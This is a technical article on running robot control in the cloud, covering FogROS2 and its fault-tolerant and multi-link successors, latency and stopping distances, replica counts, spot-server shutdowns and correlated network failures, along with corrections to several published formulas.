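# Running a robot's control in the cloud: replication, lost connections and what must stay on board

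## How a robot's control is divided between the machine and a remote server

Cloud robotics means running part of a robot's software on remote computers that the robot reaches over a network. Kehoe, Patil and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation*, apply the idea to any robot or automation system that does not hold all its sensing, computation and memory in one standalone machine. Typically the robot sends camera images or other sensor data to a server, and the server returns something the robot can act on, such as a map, a path or a series of arm movements. The rest of the software runs on board, meaning on the robot itself, and needs no network. The remote part works only while the server is running and the robot has a working access link, its own connection to the internet over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

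In the 1990s, before the term "cloud robotics" existed, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo built small humanoids whose motors and sensors were physically separate from their high-level software. Kuffner, a researcher at Google, cited these robots in *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (2010), where he argued that moving heavy computing to a data centre would make robots cheaper and lighter and let them run longer on a battery. *Cloud Robotics and Automation* (Goldberg and Kehoe, 2013) credits Kuffner with the term. It also identifies the main difficulty, which is that cloud computing is hard to combine with real-time constraints, though many jobs, such as tidying a room, are not urgent.

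Fog robotics is meant to address that difficulty. According to *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025), Cisco introduced "fog computing", which places small servers at the edge of the network, close to the devices that use them. *Fog Robotics for Efficient, Fluent and Robust Human-Robot Interaction* (Gudi et al., 2018) applied this to robots. A request goes first to a nearby server, then to a larger one, and reaches the cloud only if neither can handle it.

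Large AI models have since renewed the interest. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), Pohland, Foukas and colleagues found that their programs for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects together took about 50 gigabytes of memory, while a common on-board computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin AGX, had 32. A bigger board can hold them but can shorten a robot's battery life by several hours. The on-board computer may also be slower than a server. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a powerful server reached over Wi-Fi returned results up to about three times faster than the robot's own computer, including network time.

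### FogROS2: moving a program without rewriting it

*FogROS2* (Ichnowski, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made it easy to move parts of ordinary robot software to the cloud. Much of that software uses ROS 2, the second version of the open-source Robot Operating System, in which an application consists of separate programs ("nodes") that exchange messages. One node might send camera images, a second turn them into a map and a third plan a path. A launch script lists the nodes to start. The developer changes a few lines of that script to mark which nodes belong in the cloud, and leaves the robot's own code unchanged. FogROS2 then rents a cloud computer, sets up an encrypted connection, copies the marked nodes to it and starts all the nodes.

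Heavy calculations ran much faster in the cloud. Planning a collision-free motion through a model apartment took 157.6 seconds on the computer that stood in for the robot and 3.50 seconds through the cloud, including 0.04 seconds of network time. The time needed to choose how to grip an object fell from 14 seconds to 1.2. Much of the difference came from the hardware, because the motion-planning test compared two cores of a low-power processor with a 96-core server.

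An uncompressed camera image took 1,401 milliseconds to make the round trip, and video compression cut that to 38. In mapping tests, mapping in the cloud was slower than mapping on the robot alone when FogROS2 compressed each image separately, and became faster only with video compression. Distance also added delay. A round trip from the west coast of the United States took 6.1 milliseconds to the nearest data centre and 74 to one in the east.

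Ichnowski and colleagues warned that feedback control loops, computations with a time limit and safety-critical computations are not always suited to the cloud, because the round-trip time is unpredictable. Starting a new Amazon cloud computer took at least 85 seconds. If a robot's only server failed while the robot was moving, a replacement rented only then would come far too late.

### The layers of control

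Whether a computation can run on a remote server despite the network delay depends on how often the robot needs a new result. Engineers usually arrange control in layers, with each layer setting targets for the faster one below it.

The fastest layers drive the motors. *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing*, a 2019 paper from the German Aerospace Center, gives typical rates of 20,000 to 100,000 cycles a second for motor control, which runs on a chip inside the robot, and 500 to 10,000 for the control of joint position and torque. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* for its widely used research arm allow an outside computer to steer the arm only if the round trip, the computer's calculation and the arm's own processing together take less than one millisecond. Even the 6.1-millisecond round trip in the FogROS2 test is more than six times that limit. If a command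 arrives too late, the arm discards it and, for that step, either extrapolates its previous motion or repeats the last torques. It stops after 20 missed commands in a row, which takes about a fiftieth of a second.

Balance is nearly as demanding. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a slow layer that interprets scenes and instructions, a middle layer that sets joint targets 200 times a second and a bottom layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The bottom layer is a network of only 10 million parameters, while the models that process language and images have billions. The humanoid in *RAPID* (2026) has a similar arrangement, setting joint targets 50 times a second and torques 1,000 times a second. A large model cannot take over the lower layers because, as *LeVERB* (2025) explains, its size makes it slow, and the resulting movements are late or jerky.

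A safety function such as collision avoidance can be too slow even when it runs on board. Pohland and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot with three different on-board computers, having it turn a corner and meet an obstacle missing from its map. The robot avoided the obstacle in all twenty runs with either of the two stronger computers, but in only 70 per cent of runs with the weakest. The average time to update the map was about the same on all three, but some updates on the weakest took up to half a second, and these delays caused the failures.

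A robot that handles objects with a large model can tolerate slightly more delay, because the model sends movements in batches. In the same study, each batch held 50 movements, and the robot carried out 20 before switching to the next batch. The researchers expected the method to cope with delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds. On the Jetson Orin AGX, which needed 440 milliseconds per batch, the arm ran out of movements, jerked, and completed its task in 30 per cent of attempts instead of 80 per cent.

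Motion planning can take seconds, or minutes on a weak computer, as long as the robot can stand still while it waits. Choosing what to do takes even longer. Pohland and colleagues asked a robot whether somebody had left the laboratory door open. The robot took an average of 312 seconds to find out with a data-centre processor and 511 seconds with the Jetson Orin AGX. Most of the difference was time spent running the model that interprets images.

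IEEE's overview *Cloud robotics* describes the division that follows from these rates. Reactive safety functions run on board, perception and local planning run on nearby servers, and training, fleet coordination and long-range optimisation run in the cloud. This is a reasonable starting point, but it sorts functions by how quickly they must respond when everything is working. A robot can wait several seconds for some results and still end up in a bad position if they never arrive.

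### Delay, availability and safe states

Ichnowski and colleagues define latency as the time between an event and the robot's reaction to it, including the time taken by the camera, both directions of the network and the calculation. Latency is different from the control rate. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's robot model takes about 250 milliseconds to go from observation to action, but it controls the robot at an effective 50 steps a second because each result contains several actions. The motion looks smooth, but if a person steps in front of the arm, the model's commands don't reflect this for about a quarter of a second.

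Because rare delays cause the trouble, engineers quote P99 latency, the delay that 99 of 100 requests stay within, instead of the average. If a robot sends ten requests a second, about one request every ten seconds will take longer than this. Whether that matters depends on the deadline, the latest time at which acting on the answer is still safe or useful.

Availability is the share of time in which a service answers. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, notes that operators often calculate it as the share of well-formed requests that succeed. At 99.9 per cent availability, a service can be down for almost nine hours a year, possibly all at once. The figure also depends on where the operator measures it, because availability measured at the server can be perfect while a robot in a basement has no network connection. Operators can raise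 availability by running replicas, which are copies of the same service on separate servers. FogROS2-FT, a successor of FogROS2, sends each request to more than one replica.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists availability and safety as separate attributes of a dependable system. A robot that stands still all day may be safe but do no useful work. A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without causing harm. For a slow warehouse robot, this usually means stopping and staying still. A machine is fail-safe if it goes to a safe state when something fails, and fail-operational if it goes on controlling itself after a failure. It must be fail-operational where stopping at once would be dangerous. A drone that switches off its motors in mid-air falls, so it needs a fallback controller, a simpler on-board program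 that takes over and lands it.

### No answer, a late answer and a wrong answer

A remote service may give a robot no answer because the server has crashed, the access link has broken or the robot has driven out of coverage. Loss of coverage has little to do with how fast the service is. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) points out that a moving robot needs a connection both where it sends the request and where it collects the result, so a lower average latency does not guarantee that it can continue its task. The robot cannot tell these three causes apart, and at first it cannot tell them from an ordinary delay.

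According to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the cloud's reply describes the scene when the camera captured it, which may have changed by the time the robot acts. How much harm this does depends on the task. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm moved a cup in batches of 25 actions and waited for the server between batches. The round trip ranged from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds depending on the computer, and the arm slowed from 17.7 actions a second to 5.0. The cup did not move on its own, so the delay mostly made the task take longer.

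Much smaller delays can matter when the arm must keep moving. Pohland and colleagues tested a task in which one arm passes a roll of tape to another. When they added a variable network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way, the success rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent. If they ran the test twenty times, as they did in their on-board tests, that is a difference of only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But success in avoiding obstacles also fell, from 100 to 80 per cent, and a faster server brought success on the tape task back to 80 per cent. The robot is affected by the total delay, whether it comes from the network or the processor.

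A server can return a wrong answer on time and in the right format, and availability figures include it as a success. The cause can be an error in the model or an attempt to save bandwidth. When Pohland and colleagues cut the video for their mapping program from 15 images a second to one, the map contained only 71 per cent of the 59 objects in the full-rate map. A robot using it would have had no warning that the other objects were missing. Sending the same reduced video to a second replica would not help, since it would run the same program and miss the same objects.

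### What a delay costs in metres

For a moving robot, delay turns directly into distance. Suppose the robot travels at speed v when an obstacle appears, and the command to brake takes effect after a delay T. Until then the robot covers a distance of vT. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a and needs a further v²/(2a) to stop. The total stopping distance is

d = vT + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, needs 0.75 metres to stop if it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It also travels at full speed during any delay between the obstacle appearing and the brakes engaging. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.15 metres, for a total of 0.90 metres. A delay of 1.3 seconds adds 1.95 metres, for a total of 2.70 metres.

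The same formula gives the deadline for an answer. If a person is standing 2 metres ahead and the robot needs 0.75 metres to brake, it can travel 1.25 metres before braking, which takes 0.83 seconds. A correct report of the person is early enough if it arrives after 0.1 seconds but too late after 1.3 seconds. The deadline is shorter if the person is walking towards the robot. The operator can gain time by driving the robot more slowly, but Pohland and colleagues note that a slower robot gets less done in a warehouse or factory.

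If no reply comes from the server, T has no upper limit, and a robot that brakes only on the server's command will keep driving until it hits something. Better brakes or a lower average latency would not prevent this. Only something on board can limit T, for example a watchdog, a timer that triggers a preset action such as braking if no valid message arrives in time. For each machine, the designer has to decide what it should do if no further reply ever comes. This is easy for a slow cart on an empty floor and much harder for a car in traffic or a humanoid in mid-step.

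## FogROS2-FT: sending each request to several cloud servers

FogROS2-FT reduces the chance that a robot gets no answer from the cloud. It runs replicas in several data centres, sends every request to all of them and uses the first answer that arrives.

Chen, Hari and colleagues (2024) list several problems that *FogROS2-FT* should withstand. A server may disappear because of an outage or because it was a cheap one that the provider can take back. Too many robots may share a server and slow it down. Some algorithms take an unpredictable amount of time even on a healthy server because they search at random. A second copy helps in all these cases, unless the same problem affects both copies at once.

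### The path of one request

If a robot arm needs to know how to grip an object, its control program sends a request just as it would to another program on the same computer. It uses a ROS 2 "service", which lets one program send a request and another reply. An on-board proxy, a small go-between program, reads the request and the unique identifier that ROS 2 has attached to it. The proxy records the identifier in a table, along with instructions for what to do when an answer arrives and what to do if none arrives in time.

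The proxy then sends the encrypted request to every replica. On each server, another proxy turns it back into an ordinary ROS 2 request, runs the grasp planner and returns the result with the same identifier. The on-board proxy passes the first answer to the control program and marks the request as done. When the second answer arrives with the same identifier, the proxy drops it. The control program sends one request and receives one reply, so its developer does not have to change the code.

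If no answer arrives before the time limit, the on-board proxy runs its timeout instruction, which may give the control program an empty response. The program then stops waiting, but its developer still has to decide what the robot should do. An empty list from an obstacle detector normally means that the way is clear, so a program that handled a timeout the same way would drive on without a working detector. The developer has to distinguish a timeout from a result with no obstacles and link the timeout to a safe action such as braking.

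Sending several copies of each request takes more bandwidth. A robot with a slow connection can instead send one copy to a gateway, a better-connected server that forwards it to the replicas. But if the gateway fails, no replica receives the request.

FogROS2-FT also monitors the servers and, when one shuts down, rents another, installs the service on it and reconnects the service to the robot. The new server usually has a different network address, so the proxies identify each other by a calculated identifier rather than by address. They find each other through a small directory server. No robot data passes through the directory, so its failure does not stop the system. By default, each service has at least two replicas in different data centres, and the operator can add or remove them while the robot is working.

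### What the design assumes

Chen and colleagues assume that services are stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current request. A motion planner is stateless if every request contains the start, the goal and the obstacles. A mapping service usually keeps state, because it builds on earlier images. If one replica had just restarted, its map would differ from those of the other replicas, and the robot might receive answers based on different maps. Developers of stateful services have to use special interfaces to keep the replicas consistent. ROS Index's *FOROS* page describes another approach, a group of ROS 2 programs in which one is active and the others stand by with copies of its state. The group keeps these copies consistent using Raft, an algorithm that accepts a change only once a majority of the group has recorded it.

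The design also assumes that servers, networks and faults are independent. If one fault, such as an error in a system they all use, can disable every replica, extra copies give much less protection than the calculation below suggests.

The last assumption is that the robot has a stable connection to at least one server. This excludes failures of the access link, which all the copies of a request normally share. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this link can be a single point of failure, and their later system, FogROS2-PLR, adds a second link. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* recommends that a robot be able to switch to a backup server or an on-board program when offloading fails. FogROS2-FT supplies the backup server, but the developer has to supply the on-board program.

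### How many replicas a robot needs

The share of time in which a server is unavailable depends on how long it runs between failures and how long it takes to recover:

u = recovery time / (running time + recovery time)

Chen and colleagues use the example of a spot server, a cheap rented machine that the provider may shut down at short notice. It runs for 15 hours on average before a shutdown, and replacing it takes up to 20 minutes. If replacement takes the full 20 minutes, the fraction of time the server is unavailable is u = 20/920, or 2.2 per cent.

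If replicas fail independently, the chance that all of them are down at once is the product of their individual chances of being down. For N identical servers, each down with probability u, this is uᴺ.

| Replicas | Chance that none is running | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 191 hours |
| 2 | 0.047% | 4.1 hours |
| 3 | 0.001% | 5 minutes |

The four hours of downtime with two replicas come in short outages. Each server fails about once every 920 minutes, so one of the two fails every 460 minutes on average. In 2.2 per cent of these cases, the other server is already down. Both servers are therefore down at once about every 21,000 minutes, or roughly every 15 days. The second failure can come at any point in the first server's 20-minute recovery, so the outage lasts about 10 minutes on average.

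Ten minutes every two weeks may be acceptable for a robot arm that can stand still. But in the earlier stopping example, a robot driving towards a person had a deadline of less than a second. Even if every assumption holds, such a robot will regularly need to stop without help from the cloud.

To find the number of replicas for a given target, the operator needs the smallest N for which uᴺ is no greater than the target. Taking logarithms gives

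N = log(target) / log(u), rounded up

The formula in *FogROS2-FT* inverts this fraction. For a target of 0.01 per cent, the correct version gives 2.4, so the robot needs three replicas. The printed version gives 0.42, which rounds up to one, and it would give one for any target stricter than a single server's failure rate.

Two spot servers have almost five times the target downtime of 0.01 per cent, although Chen and colleagues write that two match Amazon's guarantee for ordinary servers. The target follows from the 99.99 per cent uptime they give for ordinary servers elsewhere in the paper.

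Faster recovery can help as much as another replica. In *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024), starting an Amazon server from a prepared image and loading a language model took 183 seconds. With that recovery time, two servers that each run for 15 hours between failures would both be down 0.001 per cent of the time. That is about the same as the share of time that three servers would all be down if each took 20 minutes to recover.

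### Spot servers: cheap, but often unavailable together

Replication normally multiplies the bill, and spot servers are meant to prevent this. Google Cloud discounts them by up to 91 per cent. For the object-detection test, Chen and colleagues price one ordinary server at 40 cents an hour, two at 80 cents and two spot servers at 34 cents.

In most of the tests, two spot servers cost between 5 and 17 per cent less than a single ordinary server. They cost less than half as much only in the most demanding motion-planning test, at $1.68 an hour instead of $3.58. An operator could also combine one ordinary server with one spot server. For object detection this would cost about 57 cents an hour. If the ordinary server achieved its 99.99 per cent availability and failures were independent, both servers would be down at the same time about 0.0002 per cent of the time.

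The 15-hour figure is optimistic for the large models that many newer robots use, because they need graphics processors (GPUs), which are scarcer than ordinary processors. Mao and colleagues found that spot servers without GPUs were available 95.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time, but those with GPUs only 16.7 to 90.4 per cent. For the 0.01 per cent target, the formula gives four replicas at 90.4 per cent availability. At 16.7 per cent it gives 51, which would make no economic sense.

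Shutdowns of nearby servers are also not independent. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Ding-Dong Ditch*, ran groups of spot servers at Amazon and Microsoft and recorded 2,635 shutdowns. Of these, 92.9 per cent came within three minutes of another shutdown of the same server type in the same zone, a part of a cloud region. These servers draw on the same spare capacity, so the provider tends to take back many at once. Two replicas of the same type in one zone would therefore often shut down together, and multiplying their individual chances of shutdown would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both.

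In a two-month record, Mao and colleagues found that spot shutdowns in different zones of the same region often coincided, while there was little or no correlation between regions. Operators of FogROS2-FT should therefore place replicas in different regions, since two data centres in the same region may run short of capacity together. This reduces the risk of simultaneous spot shutdowns, but a software error or a failure in a shared service can still affect several regions.

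Providers warn only 30 seconds to two minutes before they shut down a spot server, which is too short even for the 183-second start that Mao and colleagues measured. A replacement may also be unavailable. According to *SkyNomad* (2026), failed attempts to rent a spot server correlate strongly with shutdowns, because both happen when capacity runs out. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, the spot servers they needed were unavailable 21 per cent of the time in Amazon's Oregon region, one of the two regions that Chen and colleagues used. During such a shortage, recovery can take much longer than 20 minutes if the system keeps trying the same region.

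SkyServe, built by Mao and colleagues, runs more replicas on spot servers than it needs, spreads them over regions and providers, and rents ordinary servers when spot servers run out. This cost 43 per cent less on average than using ordinary servers alone. Unlike FogROS2-FT, SkyServe sends each request to only one replica, so a request may have to start again if its server disappears partway through.

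### What the tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested FogROS2-FT on motion planning, object detection, image segmentation and a physical robot arm. It can spread replicas over several cloud providers, but in all the tests both replicas were Amazon spot servers, one in California and one in Oregon. The tests therefore do not show what happens when a whole provider fails. In the latency tests, a workstation with a wired connection replaced the robot, so the results do not include the delays and dropouts of Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

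The motion-planning tests used three virtual environments, with 100 runs in each and a limit of 100 seconds per run. The planner searches for a path partly at random, so it can take much longer on some runs than others, even for the same problem. Running two planners at once and using whichever path is found first avoids many of the slow runs.

If one server has a 10 per cent chance of taking longer than a certain time, two independent servers have a 1 per cent chance of both taking longer. The P99 latency of the pair is therefore the P90 latency of a single server, the delay that 90 of 100 requests stay within. Adding the second server reduces P99 latency a lot only if the slowest few runs are far slower than the rest.

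Chen and colleagues tested image processing with two models, using 300 runs per test. YOLOv8 finds objects and draws boxes around them, while Segment Anything, a larger model, traces their outlines. Each model ran under normal conditions and with an artificial fault. For YOLOv8, they added 100 milliseconds of network delay to the servers in California. For Segment Anything, they had another program send requests to the same servers, as happens when robots share a GPU.

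| Test | Fault | Average latency divided by | P99 latency divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion planning, "Cubicles" | none | 1.22 | 5.53 |
| Motion planning, "TwistyCool" | none | not given | 1.42 |
| Segment Anything | none | not given | 1.3 |
| Segment Anything | competing requests | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| YOLOv8 | none | about 1 | about 1 |
| YOLOv8 | 100 ms network delay | 2.1 | 3.9 |

These figures come from the body of the paper and do not match the abstract, which gives P99 improvements of 2.0 for object detection and 2.1 for segmentation.

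The largest improvement, 5.53, is the least certain because, with 100 runs, the P99 latency depends on the slowest one or two, and a single unusually slow run could change it considerably. The smaller improvement in the average is more reliable. YOLOv8 gained nothing under normal conditions because its running time varies little. Its large gain with the added delay is also expected, since the second replica in Oregon had a normal connection. The same delay on the robot's own access link would have slowed the answers from both replicas.

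In the physical test, a UR10e industrial arm from Universal Robots moved a plastic CD player back and forth between two areas for hours. A camera on the arm's wrist sent images to two spot servers, which calculated the player's position from a printed marker. The motion planner ran on a computer near the arm.

While the arm worked, Chen and colleagues shut down one server by hand. The arm continued with answers from the other, and FogROS2-FT started a replacement. When they then shut down the second server, the arm continued with answers from the replacement. This is good evidence that the system can lose a server and recover without interrupting the task. But at least one server was always running, and the arm's connection stayed up. And as in the earlier test with the cup, a late answer would mostly have delayed the task.

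Chen and colleagues have published the code and the raw logs behind the figures, so others can check the latency results.

### The first answer may be wrong

The on-board proxy checks whether an answer belongs to an open request, but not whether the answer is correct. If a replica with a damaged model file fails to detect a person and its answer arrives first, the robot receives that answer. The proxy then drops the correct answer from the other replica as a duplicate.

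Wrong answers may arrive sooner than correct ones. A planner that gives up early and reports that no path exists can reply before another replica finds one. An attacker who controls a replica can skip the calculation and reply at once.

In that case, adding replicas makes the robot more vulnerable. Suppose each server has a 1 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others, and the attacker always replies first. The chance that the robot receives false answers is then 1 per cent with one server, about 2 per cent with two and about 3 per cent with three. If a faulty replica is no faster than the others, the chance of a wrong answer to any single request stays at 1 per cent, however many replicas there are. Replication makes a missing answer much less likely, but it does not reduce the chance of a wrong one.

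Encryption does not solve this problem. FogROS2-FT builds on *FogROS2-SGC* (Chen, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), which connects robots and servers over the public internet. FogROS2-SGC encrypts each message so that outsiders cannot read it, adds a digital fingerprint that reveals any change on the way, and signs the fingerprint so that the receiver can confirm who sent the message. This protects against an attacker on the network who alters messages or pretends to be a server. But if an attacker takes over an authorised server, the server's false answers carry a valid signature. Each additional replica is another machine that holds valid credentials and can read the robot's camera images.

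### Majority voting and its price

A robot can protect itself against some wrong answers by comparing those of several replicas. To tolerate f wrong replicas, it needs 2f + 1 in total, so that the correct ones are always in the majority. With three replicas, for example, it tolerates one that is wrong by acting only when two agree. The vote counter should run on board, because a voting server in the cloud could fail or come under attack.

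Voting takes longer because the robot has to wait for a second matching answer. It is also less available, because two of the three servers must be running. At the earlier failure rate of 2.2 per cent, at least two of the three servers are down 0.14 per cent of the time, or about 12 hours a year. This is three times as long as with two replicas and the first-answer rule, although the operator pays for an extra server. If one server is down and another returns a wrong answer, the two remaining answers differ, and the robot cannot tell which is correct.

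The answers must also be comparable. This is easy for a yes-or-no question and manageable for object detection, where the voter can check whether two boxes mostly overlap. Comparison does not work for a randomised motion planner, because one replica may find a path to the left of a table and another a path to the right. Both paths are correct, but averaging them could send the robot into the table.

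The operator could make the planners produce the same path by giving them the same random numbers. But then they would make the same lucky and unlucky choices, so on identical servers they would take about the same time. The operator would lose most of the improvement in P99 latency seen in the planning tests, because it came from the differences between runs.

For motion planning, it is usually better to check the answer than to vote on it. An on-board program can test whether the proposed path collides with any known obstacle, which takes much less computing than finding a path. This check works with a single replica and also catches errors that all the replicas share. Object detection has no equally simple check, because checking whether the model has missed a person means detecting people again. Voting among copies of the same model does not help either, since they usually make the same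 mistakes. A separate on-board distance sensor can detect obstacles independently of the model.

### Later alternatives and use in practice

Engineers of large web services sent duplicate requests long before FogROS2-FT. *LA-IMR* (2025), which deals with slow responses in cloud robotics, traces the idea to Dean and Barroso, two Google engineers who proposed "hedged requests", in which the sender waits briefly and sends a second copy only if the first is slow. This uses far less computing than sending every request twice, but the wait takes up part of the robot's deadline. LA-IMR criticizes such methods for reacting only after delays have begun to grow. Its own method predicts delays and directs requests or adds servers in advance.

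Another option is to predict which server is most likely to answer in time and send the request only there. Liyanage, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware and Stable Edge Server Selection Under Network Latency SLOs*, tested this with several nearby servers and a half-second deadline. Choosing the server with the lowest predicted average delay missed the deadline for 39 per cent of requests. Accounting for the prediction's uncertainty reduced this to 34 per cent, still about a third of requests, although the average delay of 0.429 seconds was within the deadline. If two servers each missed the deadline for 39 per cent of requests independently, both would miss it for only 15 per cent, so sending each request to both could help more than better prediction. However, if both requests used the same access link, the answers would often be late together.

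FogROS2-FT does not seem to have a documented commercial deployment, and its published tests come from its developers. The public package of the original FogROS2, which Ichnowski and colleagues maintain, was last updated in April 2024 and supports only Humble, a version of ROS 2 from 2022. A company using the package today would have to do much of the maintenance itself.

In *ROSA*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system for factories, in which many robots share a group of data-centre GPUs at Nvidia. Some GPUs stand by with the models already loaded, and when an active GPU fails, the system redirects its robots to a spare. Jiang and colleagues decided against having all the GPUs share the normal work, because the system would then have to recalculate which GPU serves which robot after each failure, and this could disturb robots that the failure had not affected. Keeping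 spares on standby takes fewer GPUs than running every request twice, but an answer can still be late or missing while the system switches over.

ROSA therefore has the robot check every deadline on board. In one example, a robot that picks up packages must receive its next movements within 200 milliseconds. If they do not arrive, it stops and sends the request again. After three missed deadlines in a row, it stays still and calls a person. A slower planning model has two seconds to reply. If it is late, the robot continues with its last plan. The developer chooses these reactions for each model when setting up the task. FogROS2-FT also has an on-board timeout, but it returns an empty response, and the robot's own program must then choose a safe reaction.

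## FogROS2-PLR: adding a second network connection

FogROS2-FT normally sends every copy of a request over the same access link. The later *FogROS2-PLR* (2024) uses several links at once. PLR stands for "probabilistic latency reliability", and the system aims for a high probability that an answer arrives before its deadline.

Many robots have both Wi-Fi and a mobile modem, but an operating system normally sends all internet traffic through one of them. FogROS2-PLR's routing software finds the other connections, uses them to reach the cloud as well, and sends a copy of each request over every link. As in FogROS2-FT, the servers are replicas and the robot uses the first answer, so one slow link does not delay the result. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the two systems, because FogROS2-FT mainly replicates the computing and FogROS2-PLR mainly replicates the network connections.

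### Matching links to servers

A mobile operator may have a fast route to one data centre and a slow route to another, so it matters which link carries the request to which server. For each pair of link and server, FogROS2-PLR uses the probability that the answer misses its deadline. Its matcher chooses the set of pairs with the lowest sum of these probabilities.

The sum is the wrong quantity to minimise. The robot misses its deadline only if all the copies are late, and for independent links, as for independent replicas, that probability is a product. Suppose a robot with two links and two servers can pair them in two ways:

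| Pairing | Chance that each copy is late | Sum | Chance that both are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The matcher chooses pairing B, so the robot misses its deadline once in 100 requests. With pairing A, it would miss once in 2,000. Pairing A has a worse sum because one of its connections is poor, even though a late copy does no harm when the other arrives on time.

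Pairing A is also better if the links tend to fail together. The two copies cannot both be late more often than the more reliable one is, so A misses at most once in 1,000 requests, while B would then miss more than once in 100. The developers could correct the matcher by adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the lowest sum would then give the lowest product.

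### The LSC theorem

*FogROS2-PLR* bases its theoretical case for a second link on the "LSC theorem", under which a cloud robotics system can have at most two of three properties: latency reliability, a single server and commodity hardware. "Single" means one server reached over one network path. Commodity hardware is ordinary equipment, including networks, with no timing guarantees.

Latency reliability is meant to require that the chance of missing the deadline can be held below any limit ε, however small:

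P(latency > deadline) ≤ ε, for every ε > 0

The paper prints the inequality backwards, so taken literally, a system would count as reliable for missing the deadline. With the inequality corrected, the theorem is true, but most of it follows from defining commodity hardware as unreliable. By that definition, the hardware misses the deadline with some probability p greater than zero. A system with one server and one path therefore misses it at least that often, and fails the test for any ε smaller than p.

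Several servers and paths do not make a system on ordinary hardware reliable by the theorem's own definition, although the theorem seems to imply that they do. The chance that N independent paths are all late, pᴺ, gets smaller with each path but never reaches zero, so for any number of paths there is an ε smaller than pᴺ.

The idea is more useful if the operator sets ε first, then calculates the number of paths the same way as the number of replicas. If each path misses the deadline 5 per cent of the time and the target is 0.1 per cent, the operator needs three paths, which would all miss it 0.0125 per cent of the time. With two, the figure is 0.25 per cent.

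This calculation depends on independence. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. If such a failure delays every path with probability c, the chance that the robot gets no answer in time becomes

c + (1 − c)pᴺ

Suppose a shared fault makes every link miss the deadline 0.5 per cent of the time (c), and each link otherwise misses it independently 5 per cent of the time (p). Two links then both miss the deadline 0.75 per cent of the time, and three all miss it 0.51 per cent of the time. Adding more links cannot bring the figure below 0.5 per cent, because the shared fault affects them all. The value of a second link therefore depends mainly on how often both links fail for the same reason.

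### A drive with two mobile operators

The system's developers tested it on the road by driving a car about 50 miles in 90 minutes with connections from AT&T and Verizon. The test measured only how quickly answers came back, because the cloud did not steer the car.

The P99 latency was 4,829 milliseconds with one operator alone and 3,208 with the other. With both, it fell to 1,303 milliseconds, and the mean was 289. The second link cut the rare long delays by a factor of 3.7 compared with the worse operator and 2.5 compared with the better one.

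A car travelling at 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, covers 39 metres in 1.3 seconds. That is much less than the 96 metres it would cover during the better operator's P99 delay, but still far too much for emergency braking. One request in 100 took longer than 1.3 seconds. If the car sent requests at regular intervals, these slower requests affected about 54 seconds of the drive.

Such delays also tend to come in clusters. Near Fremont in California, both links slowed down at the same time, so the second copy of each request gave little protection. A robot that depended on the cloud would have received several late answers in a row there. FogROS2-PLR has no fallback for this case and leaves what a robot should do after a missed deadline to future work.

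FogROS2-PLR also reports a test on Hello Robot's Stretch, an indoor robot with wheels and one arm, in a place with good Wi-Fi and 5G coverage. Using both links reduced the mean latency from 97 to 71 milliseconds and the P99 latency from 194 to 160. The paper gives these reductions as 36 and 33 per cent, but they are about 27 and 18 per cent. The 36 per cent is roughly how much longer the mean latency was with one link than with two, but the 33 per cent matches neither calculation. The improvement is modest because a second link helps less when the first already works well.

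### How often links fail together

Newer measurements show how far real links are from being independent. For *An Evidence-Based Decision Framework for Retiring Roadside Traveler Information Infrastructure* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2026), civil engineers at the University of Maryland drove phones connected to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon along four routes in late 2025. They divided the routes into 3,723 cells, each roughly 250 metres across. The signal was weak in 27 per cent of cells for T-Mobile, 43 per cent for Verizon and 46 per cent for AT&T. All three were weak in 7.2 per cent of cells, and in 12.1 per cent on the route through the mountains. With a stricter threshold, the share of cells where all three were weak rose to 24 per cent. A weak signal does not necessarily mean a lost connection.

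Delay is more directly relevant to a robot. Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues measured it in rural Denmark for *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), using a car that sent the same amount of data over two mobile operators' networks. All the second operator's masts along the route stood at sites the first operator also used. At 4 megabits per second, 8.4 per cent of data packets took longer than 150 milliseconds on the first network and 15.3 per cent did on the second. Both networks exceeded 150 milliseconds at the same time for 1.6 per cent of packets.

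In *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen made similar measurements around Copenhagen with two mobile operators and two satellite networks, Starlink and OneWeb. The table compares how often links failed together in the three studies with the rate expected if they failed independently, which is the product of their individual failure rates.

| Place and links | What counts as failure | Expected if independent | Measured |
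|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, three mobile operators | weak signal | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Rural Denmark, two mobile operators | delay over 150 ms | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Rural Denmark, two mobile operators | delay over 800 ms | 0.25% | 0.004% |
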